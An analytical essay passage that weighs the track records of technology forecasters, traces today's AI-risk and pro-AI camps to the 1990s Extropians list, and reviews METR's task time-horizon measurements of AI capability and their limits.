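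Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 predictions. Nine volunteers, one of whom rated all 172, scored the predictions on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, rated them separately and more harshly. Both groups found a little over a tenth of the predictions impossible to decide.

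Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019. This time, 34 volunteers produced 3,078 ratings of 105 statements. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, they rated 52% of the predictions false and another 15% weakly false. The volunteers were unanimous on only five predictions, all of which they judged false. Those five were about virtual reality, which Kurzweil expected to be so convincing that people would often prefer it to meeting in person.

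A stricter grader reviewed a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, which a magazine article had cited as proof of his accuracy, and accepted hardly any of them. The same grader assessed the other people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%, while most of Alvin Toffler's and John Naisbitt's predictions were too vague to score.

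Arb Research, a small consultancy, tried a different sample: the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It searched about a third of their non-fiction, 475 files of essays, books and interviews, for predictions whose deadlines had passed. The three were famous for being entertaining, so the sample wasn't chosen for accuracy. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

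An older test is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. Kahn's biographer called it the fundamental text of futurology, according to a review of the book's record by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. The book listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 how a panel of experts had judged the list.

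| Forecasts | Graders | Judged true or mostly true |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil for 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% or 94%, on two counts |
| Kurzweil for 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% |
| Kurzweil for 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% |
| Kurzweil for 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% |
| Kurzweil, from Wikipedia's list | One strict grader | 7% |
| Asimov | Arb Research | About half |
| Clarke | Arb Research | About half |
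| Heinlein | Arb Research | About 35% |
| Kahn and Wiener for 2000 | Albright's panel | Under half |

These numbers are not a fair basis for ranking the forecasters, because the graders used different rules and the forecasts differed in difficulty. But they do make it hard to argue that only people on a California mailing list got most of their dates wrong. Kahn had advised the Department of Defense on nuclear strategy and had the backing of a research institute.

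Forecasts of AI followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts contradicted each other, and their dates were much like those of amateurs and of earlier, failed predictions. The most common forecast, from experts and amateurs alike, was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Forecasts for assemblers fell in the same range, with Hall giving 15 years, Drexler 20, and the FAQ 20 or 25. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to excite people but too distant for anyone to check the forecast soon.

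The field's founders were no better at forecasting. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the 1956 Dartmouth conference among its five case studies. The conference's organisers had hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer.

Some forecasters did much better. The strict grader who gave Kurzweil 7% gave 50% to Steve Yegge, a programmer who wrote about the industry he worked in. Bryan Caplan, an economist, got 100%, mostly by taking the cautious side of other people's rash bets. The grader picked these two from memory, knowing they had done well, so they are not a fair sample. Still, the difference is suggestive, because Yegge knew his subject in detail, whereas the futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to everything from microchips to old age.

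The grant-maker who commissioned Arb's work found it encouraging for AI forecasting, arguing that if novelists could get a third to a half of their offhand long-range predictions right, people who spend thousands of hours on a forecast deserve at least a hearing. He had a stake in the result, because he had already argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. One reader replied that elaborate modern forecasts are made partly to look respectable, and might be less accurate than Asimov's for that reason. Nobody can settle this yet, because it is too early to score the modern forecasts.

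### Why graders disagree

Much of the gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the strict grader's 7% comes from partial credit, and dishonesty is not needed to explain it. Many of Kurzweil's predictions have several parts, and Armstrong's volunteers could call one "weakly true" if most of it was right. Another grader, who required every part to be right, put the score at 10% to 20% and said it would have been higher if he had split the predictions into single sentences.

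Splitting forecasts into separate claims can distort the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got one out of two for predicting that local roads would mostly stay the same. A reader of Armstrong's results pointed out that a thousand predictions about computer performance, one for each of a thousand consecutive minutes, would nearly all be right or wrong together.

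Words such as "common" and "typical" also make forecasts hard to grade. Kurzweil seems to have counted a technology as common once people could buy it, whereas his graders wanted to see it around them. Some graders may also have been unaware of products that did exist. Context can also change what a sentence means. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at your front door, cash on delivery. Arb's graders took this as a forecast of cheap trips for the public and marked it wrong. A reader thought it meant that the technology would be ready for anyone willing to pay the enormous bill. On that reading, the forecast was conditional and arguably correct. Arb had offered a small bounty for corrections and received similar arguments about several entries.

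Anyone scoring these forecasts must also decide how to treat those that came true late. Kurzweil's defenders say that many of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. His forecast that most meetings would take place remotely was false in 2019 and true in 2020, because of a pandemic that had nothing to do with his reasoning. A forecast that comes true ten years late is nearly right for someone who wants to know whether a technology is possible, but badly wrong for someone deciding when to prepare for it.

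The largest difficulty is that nobody knows what score to expect. Armstrong wrote that even 30% was far better than chance, but when several readers asked what chance would be, he had no figure. The prediction for 2019 that the volunteers rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue. How much credit that deserves is debatable, though Armstrong defended it, arguing that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes.

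The forecasts would be easier to judge if they had included probabilities. Hanson told the Extropians in July 1998 that an accurate forecaster doesn't need to rule anything out, only to give a higher probability to what turns out to be the right answer. By that standard, someone who gave assemblers a 20% chance by 2015 made a small error compared with someone who gave them 95%. A date listed alone in a magazine table could reflect either probability.

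Few studies have systematically measured the accuracy of long-range forecasts. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, set out to check at least 400 old forecasts and test whether accuracy varied with the method, time frame or field. Two other reviews of long-range forecasting found success rates of 76% and 37%, but these are hard to compare without knowing how difficult the questions were.

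### Matter and information

The accuracy of a forecast seems to depend more on its field than on who made it. In Albright's review, about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computing and communications were right, against fewer than half in every other field. Chips were getting steadily cheaper, and Kahn and Wiener only had to assume that this trend would continue. One of the people who graded Kurzweil's forecasts noticed a similar pattern, with Kurzweil expecting too much change in hardware and biology but doing much better on software. He predicted carbon nanotube chips, which did not arrive, and speech recognition, live captions and translation apps, which did, though several of them came closer to 2019 than to 2009.

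The 1990s communities fit this pattern. Their forecasts about rearranging matter in factories, frozen tissue or ageing bodies have failed or not been tested. They did best with money and markets, which exist mainly as records on computers. Space travel disappointed almost everyone, Heinlein above all. Space had turned out to be barren and "mind-wrenchingly expensive to reach", according to an essay posted to the Extropians list in December 1999.

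Premise 1 of the base-rate argument, that most dated forecasts failed, is accurate for molecular assemblers and radical life extension. It is too harsh for computing, and it is too early to say for human-level AI. A sceptic who applies the assembler's failure rate to AI has picked the technology with the worst record. Albright's 80% success rate is also a weak basis for optimism about AI, because most of those successes were faster or cheaper versions of existing machines. Nobody in 1967 or 1995 had a trend line for intelligence. The December 1999 essay observed that Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion but could not make a bed.

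## Shared people, forums and bundles of belief

The failure rate of the 1990s forecasts applies to today's AI forecasts only if people now form their beliefs about the future as the Extropians did. The simplest reason to think they do is that some of them are the same people. In his essay series *Extropia's Children* (2022), Jon Evans, a novelist and software engineer, traces today's worries about AI back to the Extropians' email list. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) begins its history of AI safety with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who both posted on that list.

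### One list, opposed camps

Some time after founding the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky came to believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone unless its makers first worked out how to give it the right goals. He stopped trying to build such a machine and began working on that problem. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a website about clear thinking whose readers became known as rationalists, and many early AI safety researchers came from that community. In 2022 he announced that humanity would almost certainly fail and could at best "die with dignity".

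Bostrom went to Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought AI risk to a wide audience. Drexler and Anders Sandberg, another regular on the list, joined him there. Drexler's own account of AI, published in 2019, is much less alarming than Bostrom's. He expected superhuman ability to come as a large collection of separate services, each built for a limited task, rather than as a single agent with its own goals.

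Hanson became an economist at George Mason University and a well-known sceptic about AI doom. He expects machines to overtake people eventually, but through the work of many competing firms rather than one program that suddenly surpasses everybody. Max More, who ran the cryonics company Alcor for much of the 2010s, thinks doing without advanced AI is the greater danger.

In January 2026 More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, an artist and transhumanist writer, met online to debate AI risk. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky defended the claim in the title of his recent book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued that nobody can inspect what goes on inside a large language model, so a superintelligence built by the same methods would be fatal. He wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in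 countries that refused to comply, and said he would consider the result a success if humanity survived, even after a conventional war. More replied that everyone alive is already dying of old age and that AGI could help. Others on the panel preferred several imperfect layers of protection to Yudkowsky's demand for perfect safety. Vita-More told them that they had known each other for decades and were "not aligned".

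The reporter, who places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp", felt he was watching a revival of the old list. Yet people who had learned to argue about the future there had ended up on opposite sides. The list's habits alone can't have produced the forecast of doom, because More doesn't share it.

A sceptic can still point out that all four panellists thought machines far more capable than people were a serious prospect and could decide what happens to everyone. If the Extropians tended to expect too much too soon, More and Yudkowsky could both have kept that habit, and both could be wrong about when such machines will arrive. But their shared past doesn't help settle which of them is right about what the machines would do.

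### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

Yudkowsky has an unusually long record, much of it in writing. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reviewed part of it after the "die with dignity" essay frightened many readers, some of whom he thought were simply taking Yudkowsky's word. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), he argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had studied the subject for a long time. Garfinkel still put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended) at a low to middle single-digit percentage, and called even that "extremely high".

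His first example is an essay that Yudkowsky last revised in 1999, when he was about 20. It predicts that nanotechnology will arrive "no later than 2010", three years before the date that Yudkowsky attributed to Drexler. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology would be powerful enough to destroy the planet and that somebody was virtually certain to misuse it, so he badly wanted superintelligence to come first. Garfinkel understands this race to be a large part of why the Singularity Institute was founded. The 2010 deadline was for the technology, not the end of the world. But Yudkowsky later quoted another of his estimates from 1999, which put "nanowar" before 2015 and a self-improving AI's leap beyond humanity in 2020.

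How he got to 2010 matters more for the second premise than the date itself. He mentions a graph of the smallest amount of material that people could manipulate, which reached the scale of atoms in about 2035. He dropped that projection for an earlier date because laboratories had since produced exciting results, such as spelling "IBM" in xenon atoms.

In the second example, from 2001, Yudkowsky and his colleagues guessed that their own AI would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. The institute was also designing a programming language, Flare, and promised in its documentation concepts that nobody had seen before. Garfinkel found little in this work that later proved useful for building AI.

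His later examples are harder to score. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights and little computing power to write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. He argued, among other things, that a human genome takes up less than a gigabyte and that a small difference in brain design separates people from chimpanzees. Garfinkel found such reasons much too weak to support a prediction of a sudden rise in economic output of more than a dozen orders of magnitude.

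Hanson thought that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and accumulated knowledge. Events have favoured Hanson on that point, because today's leading systems needed enormous amounts of computing power and data. But he had also praised Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts and rules by hand, and Cyc now looks like a dead end. We don't yet know whether the last step to superintelligence will be sudden, as Yudkowsky expected.

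### Replies to Garfinkel

Yudkowsky's defenders first objected that the evidence was old. One compared the nanotechnology essay to something written at school, and said that as a schoolboy he had believed any nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. Garfinkel replied that very few 20-year-olds conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, and then found an organisation and spend years of their lives trying to prevent it. He also thought the old belief was unusually relevant because it was so similar to the present one. Both involved a near-certain disaster, in the near future, from a technology that did not yet exist.

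Yudkowsky has also disowned his early writing. On his website, he tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. A failed forecast stays on his record even if he disowns it, but the disavowal could show that he has learned from it. Garfinkel looked for what he had learned and found that, in his accounts of his early mistakes, Yudkowsky mostly explains why he took so long to see that AI itself was dangerous and says little about why he got the dates wrong.

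Yudkowsky addressed the dates in a later dialogue. He wrote that almost nobody in 1999 attached probability distributions to forecasts, and that giving a plainly wrong date had at least let him notice his error. He also criticized people who "screw up" when young and then insist that nobody else can do better. His last point is fair, but his first is weak because Hanson had recommended probabilities to the same list in 1998.

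Defenders also pointed out that the 2001 forecast was hedged. It was described as "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding, and its range ran to 2020. But Yudkowsky was much less cautious on the list that July, writing that anyone under forty had "essentially" a "cast-iron guarantee" of not dying of old age, because everything would be settled, one way or the other, before 2030. That deadline hasn't passed, so nobody can call that prediction wrong yet.

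When another member asked for arguments based on numbers and facts, he asked what good they would do, since a person can prove anything by choosing the right ones. He preferred to put his "ear to the ground". Twenty years later he was still avoiding dates, for fear that stated numbers would be "stupider" than his intuitions. This is better evidence for the second premise than any of the missed dates, because it shows that he formed beliefs the same way before and after the disavowal. But it is evidence about only one man, and many people in today's camps publish dates, probabilities and the models behind them.

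The choice of examples drew the most complaints. Garfinkel had himself called them "cherry-picked" and said that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He defended the selection by saying that Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. He later conceded that he had picked the examples that came to mind first, after reading old white papers and mailing lists, and that he should have told his readers so. He also admitted that he had not done enough to show how the bad forecasts weigh against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject and his part in inventing it. A selection of failures can show that someone is capable of a large, confident error, but not how often he makes one.

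One AI safety researcher objected to the conclusion even if the examples were fair. The researcher argued that people who break new ground make more bold mistakes than people who say little, so a mixed record was "the price of entry", and would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then listen to him. Suppose that a research group is worth funding only if a few of Yudkowsky's main claims are true, and that he puts the probability of this at 90% while everyone else puts it at 10%. Someone who cuts his estimate to 45% and gives it 30% of the weight arrives at 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 20%. That is only twice the estimate of someone who ignores him, a difference that seldom settles whether to make a grant.

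Another reader replied that for other decisions the difference is enormous. Preventing a deadly pandemic does nothing for humanity's long-term survival if AI is going to kill everyone anyway. A funder who puts that chance at 50% will halve the value of such work, while one who puts it at 99.99%, the figure this reader attributed to Yudkowsky, will cut it to a ten-thousandth. Yudkowsky's forecasts from 1999 and 2001 are a good reason not to adopt such a number from him. Garfinkel made the related point that being first with an idea can be a sign of insight, but can also mean that the person believed it before there was enough evidence.

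### The two bundles

A typical Extropian expected and looked forward to much longer lives, molecular nanotechnology and uploading, and distrusted government. Someone in today's catastrophe camp typically expects AGI to arrive soon (short timelines). They often also expect a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time, think alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend) is very hard, and want governments to stop the most advanced projects. Each list is a bundle of logically separate beliefs that members of a community tend to hold together.

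Bundles aren't always a bad sign. One belief can be a good reason for another, and then it makes sense to hold both. But members may also pick up the fourth belief because their friends who hold the other three hold it as well. In that case, a thousand people who agree on all four are not much better evidence than a handful. The links in both bundles are of mixed quality:

| From | To | What connects them | Who accepts the first without the second |
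|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Life extension, uploading | Assemblers could repair cells or map a brain | Someone who thinks minds or bodies too complex to repair or copy |
| Life extension | Libertarian politics | Mostly company | Hughes, who wanted a democratic transhumanism |
| Short timelines | Fast takeoff | AI could speed up AI research | Someone who expects AGI soon but slow progress after it |
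| Fast takeoff | Hard alignment | Less time to correct mistakes | Yudkowsky around 2000 |
| Hard alignment | Stopping development | Also requires that a ban would work | Someone who thinks rival countries would carry on |

The setbacks in the older bundle were not independent, because much of it depended on nanotechnology, and the absence of assemblers also held up uploading and cryonics. Nothing in today's bundle depends on assemblers coming first, although some AI takeover scenarios still include them. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky expected the most extreme growth to come after AI had nanotechnology.

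Political views were the least tied to the other beliefs in the bundle. More's early principles praised spontaneous order, while Yudkowsky, one of the list's best-known members, now calls for a treaty enforced by air strikes. Beliefs about machine intelligence are evidently compatible with very different views of the state. Optimism was also only loosely tied to the rest. In 1999 Yudkowsky already expected another technology to destroy the world, and he hoped that AI would save it.

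Fast takeoff is the most interesting belief in the newer bundle. Garfinkel notes that classic presentations of AI risk began with a sudden takeoff and built the rest of the case on it. Many researchers have since moved away from that idea but remain worried. A sceptic will suspect that their worry never depended on the argument. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that the argument never required such a sudden takeoff, because a four-year climb from human level to vastly superhuman may be nearly as dangerous as a one-week climb. That reply is reasonable, since four years is not long to solve a hard technical problem and agree on laws. But a confident forecast of doom was easier to defend when people could assume that the first failure would come without warning.

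Counting how many members hold a whole bundle of beliefs can't show whether they hold it for good reasons or because they influenced one another. If half of a group held each of three unrelated beliefs, about an eighth would hold all three. If 40% held all three, something would have to connect the beliefs, but the count wouldn't show what it was. Asking people who had never read the forums would help more. If those among them who expect a fast takeoff also tend to think alignment is hard, the link probably comes from the subject itself.

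The names of the camps can mislead. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) points out that reserving the word "safety" for human extinction implies that a biased policing system isn't a safety issue for the people it harms. The label "long term" can also mislead, because loss of control over AI could cause serious harm within a decade.

### The TESCREAL dispute

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, made the best-known attempt to treat all these beliefs as one. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here is a vision of merging with machines and spreading through space. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation, and longtermism is the view that the effects of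 our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, introduces their 2024 paper, which traces the drive to build AGI to eugenics and a promise of utopia.

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres compares the seven movements to towns that have grown together until their borders can't be found. Each movement grew out of earlier ones, and the same people often shaped several. Torres also puts doomers and accelerationists in the same bundle. Both expect advanced technology to lead to a vast, rich civilisation among the stars, but they disagree over whether AI will get us there or kill us first. This fits what happened to the Extropians rather well. Profit is also a partial explanation, as Torres accepts.

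The label is too broad. Torres first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, which would mean at least four of the seven movements. Later in the same article, Torres applies the word to anyone "linked to more than one". A link need not involve agreement, and seven movements make 21 possible pairs. A donor to malaria charities who also worries about future generations could qualify without wanting to live forever or leave the planet. Overlap is easy to show under this looser definition, but it is much weaker evidence of what people think than showing that they hold most of these beliefs, as the strict definition would require.

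In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan grants the historical point. Brennan writes that Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants AI developed as fast as possible, share assumptions that outsiders easily miss. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Similarly, a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, but this would not tell the peasant which party was right about taxes.

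Brennan also objects that people accept some of these ideas and reject others. Effective altruists call this "getting off the crazy train", and they differ in where they stop. Some worry about AI but reject transhumanism, and some work on pandemics while donating a fifth of their pay for malaria nets. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, who studied effective altruists' work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, similarly found "various and contested ambitions".

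Brennan's strongest point is that someone who thinks AI may kill everybody within thirty years doesn't need longtermism to worry about it, because the eight billion people alive now are reason enough. Torres unintentionally illustrates this. As Brennan notes, Torres rejects the whole bundle but still supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky accepts much of the bundle and wants something similar, whereas More helped create part of it and wants AGI built.

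Longtermist ideas do seem to matter for more extreme choices. When asked how many people may die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky replied, according to Truthdig, that there should be enough survivors to rebuild the population, so that there would still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". Someone without that hope might accept far fewer deaths. So Torres has a point about what some believers would sacrifice, even if it has no bearing on how likely the disaster is.

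Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, attacked many of the same beliefs in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He sees the dreams of space colonies, endless life and godlike AI as one ideology of salvation through technology. Unlike Torres, he spends much of his effort on whether the dreams are feasible, and he finds that physics and biology are obstacles to several of them. This is a better kind of criticism because it doesn't depend on where the believers came from. But it has to be made separately for each belief, since the radiation and poisonous soil that make Mars a bad place to live have no bearing on whether godlike AI is possible.

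### How the AI safety community forms its beliefs

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society, and four colleagues studied the AI safety community in their ethnography *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2023). They describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined how its members recruit and advise one another online, forecast AI, write research papers and run prize competitions, and concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might join a reading group, take career advice from the same circle, get a job at an AI company and post research to the forum where the reading group found its books.

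Ahmed added in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the Overthink podcast, that recruits came mostly from a few subjects, such as computer science, mathematics, physics and philosophy. They read the same books, among them Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Much of their research appeared on web forums without peer review, and they quickly built on each other's posts because they felt the matter was urgent. An Extropian from 1995 would have found this familiar, but the funding differs. More's institute relied on small membership fees, while philanthropies and technology billionaires have put hundreds of millions of dollars into the newer field.

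Money pays for experiments that no Extropian could have run, but it also gives people salaries and reputations that depend on the danger being real. Ahmed is an open critic who said that many researchers regard this kind of work as pseudo-scientific and fear-mongering. She and her colleagues also started from the grants of a fund set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, so they were bound to find the part of the field closest to effective altruism. They show convincingly how the community keeps its ideas in circulation, but an accurate belief could circulate in the same way.

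This could be described more charitably as independence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about existential risk left behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths. One of those strengths is having strangers check the work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a small pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result, though nine seriously discussed their own limitations. Navaie coded all ten himself, and with so few papers, the true share with outside checks could be as high as 28%.

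An unreplicated paper on how a language model behaves has a different fault from the Extropians' posts about assemblers. Another laboratory could still test the paper's findings and discover an error, but nobody could have replicated the posts, because they contained no experiment. The resemblance to the 1990s is therefore closer when people argue about machines that do not exist yet than when they measure existing ones.

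### Origins and track records

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Digital cash came from the same circles as cryonics and asteroid-eating machines, but that is no reason to expect a Bitcoin payment to fail. Likewise, AI is no less dangerous because some of the first people to describe the danger wanted to have their bodies frozen.

Trusting someone less because of their record is different, and sensible. If a friend has wrongly announced three times that a shop is about to close, her fourth announcement deserves less trust. But if she shows you the eviction notice, you can read it yourself, and her earlier mistakes hardly matter. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast is likewise a reason to put less trust in his confidence about AI, but a much weaker reason to doubt an argument that a reader can check.

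The size of the discount should also depend on how a person came to their view. It should apply in full to someone who believes in AI doom mainly because Yudkowsky does, but very little to someone who reached the same view by studying how present systems misbehave. And if having posted to the Extropians' list is enough to make someone unreliable, Hanson's doubts about doom and More's hopes for AGI must be discounted along with Yudkowsky's fears.

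Most people who now publish on AI safety are further removed from the list than any of these three. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, and counted 2,182 on safety between 2020 and 2025. Their share rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Silva accepts the TESCREAL account of where the field came from, and criticises these papers for almost never mentioning race. But 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, a method hardly anyone on the list used to predict the date of the Singularity.

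## What can be observed now that could not be observed then

Premise 3 of the base-rate argument is that nothing about AI today sets its forecasts apart from the ones that failed. A fair test is to compare what an interested outsider could have checked in the early 1990s with what one could check now.

### Nanotechnology in the laboratory, 1993

For his *Wired* article *Nanotech*, Platt (1993) surveyed American laboratories to find out whether anyone was building what Drexler had described seven years earlier in *Engines of Creation*. Drexler and Ralph Merkle were designing a robot arm of about four million atoms, but only on a computer screen at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Their software could check whether an arrangement of atoms was stable. Sceptical chemists conceded that the bearings and gears would work if somebody could put the atoms in place. Nobody could, because the smallest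 control devices were still 1,000 times too big to handle single atoms in three dimensions.

Drexler had also published *Nanosystems*, a technical book that calculated, among other things, whether heat would shake the tiny machines out of alignment. Such calculations can show that physics permits a machine, but not how many inventions it will take to build one or who will pay for them.

The experiments were real but a long way from an assembler. Don Eigler's team at IBM had pushed xenon atoms across a surface with a microscope, but Merkle himself compared such work to building a wristwatch "with a sharpened stick". Nadrian Seeman had made DNA form the framework of a cube. David Blair, a biologist in Utah, was studying the motor that bacteria swim with, which spins at about 15,000 revolutions per minute and is a quarter the size of the planned arm. The motor proved that molecular machines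 can exist, but bacteria grow it, and Blair could study it only by damaging its proteins and watching what went wrong.

Edward Wolf, who had run the national nanofabrication centre at Cornell for ten years, told Platt that "we have no idea how to do 3-D assembly". He also admitted that he had never thought Drexler's work important enough to read, so his opinion of the calculations counts for little, but he was right about what laboratories could do. Merkle himself guessed that real results could come in maybe twenty years, a period that ended in 2013.

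In the 1990s, nobody had a partial assembler, a machine that did a tenth of the job and that people could test again each year. The trend lines of the time measured other things. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, held for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, but it had no bearing on how to place an atom. AI forecasters could extrapolate computing power, but they had no measure of what a machine would be able to do with it.

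### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, now has such a measure, though people argue about how good it is. Its staff pay skilled programmers to do a task and time them, then give the same task to an AI agent, a model with tools that let it run programs and fix its own mistakes. One long task is to write code that handles payments from different time zones and currencies without counting any twice. Experts took 23 hours 37 minutes on average, according to Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*.

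*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model should have a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the chance of success is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

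In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) recalculated the time-horizon figures for older models using more tasks. Lee (2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
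|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too long for METR's tasks |

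In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made its January figures for the newer models up to 20% too high. The error is small compared with the overall increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours, which is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months.

By May the best models were nearly too capable for the test to measure, so METR's staff wrote a harder one, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. Both figures come from The Information, a technology news site.

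### Problems with the measure

The time horizon estimated for any one model is uncertain. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the people it did time were a small and biased sample. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the data to see how much such errors matter. If the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, a model's horizon would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the estimate for any one model.

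Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability*, arguing that the claim that AI itself is improving exponentially has no clear meaning, because no test of AI has a scale with equal units. A degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody knows whether going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is the same improvement in ability as going from ten to twenty. This is a good objection to claims about "intelligence" in general. It matters less to someone who wants to know when AI could do a month of a programmer's work, because human time is the natural unit for that question.

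The software around a model can also change its score. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 99.9% on a set of unfamiliar puzzles when run with software that suited it and 62.7% when run with the neutral version, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

All of these are disputes about how well existing machines perform. In 1993 nobody could have argued about the error bars on an assembler.

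### Tests and real work

Sceptics have a stronger argument about what the tests leave out. METR's older tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can mark, but most jobs are messier. In the November update, METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models on its own everyday work, including two that lead its index of AI capability. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

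Reliability is the other weakness. GPT-5 first scored a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which makes β about 0.8. If the same curve held for shorter tasks, GPT-5 would have succeeded 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. This is only a rough guide, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take many more very short tasks to measure. But it does explain how a model with a long 50% horizon can still need constant checking at work.

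Companies have begun to publish figures from their own research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses them to calculate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths projected from test scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam concludes that the charts badly mislead people about the present as well as the future.

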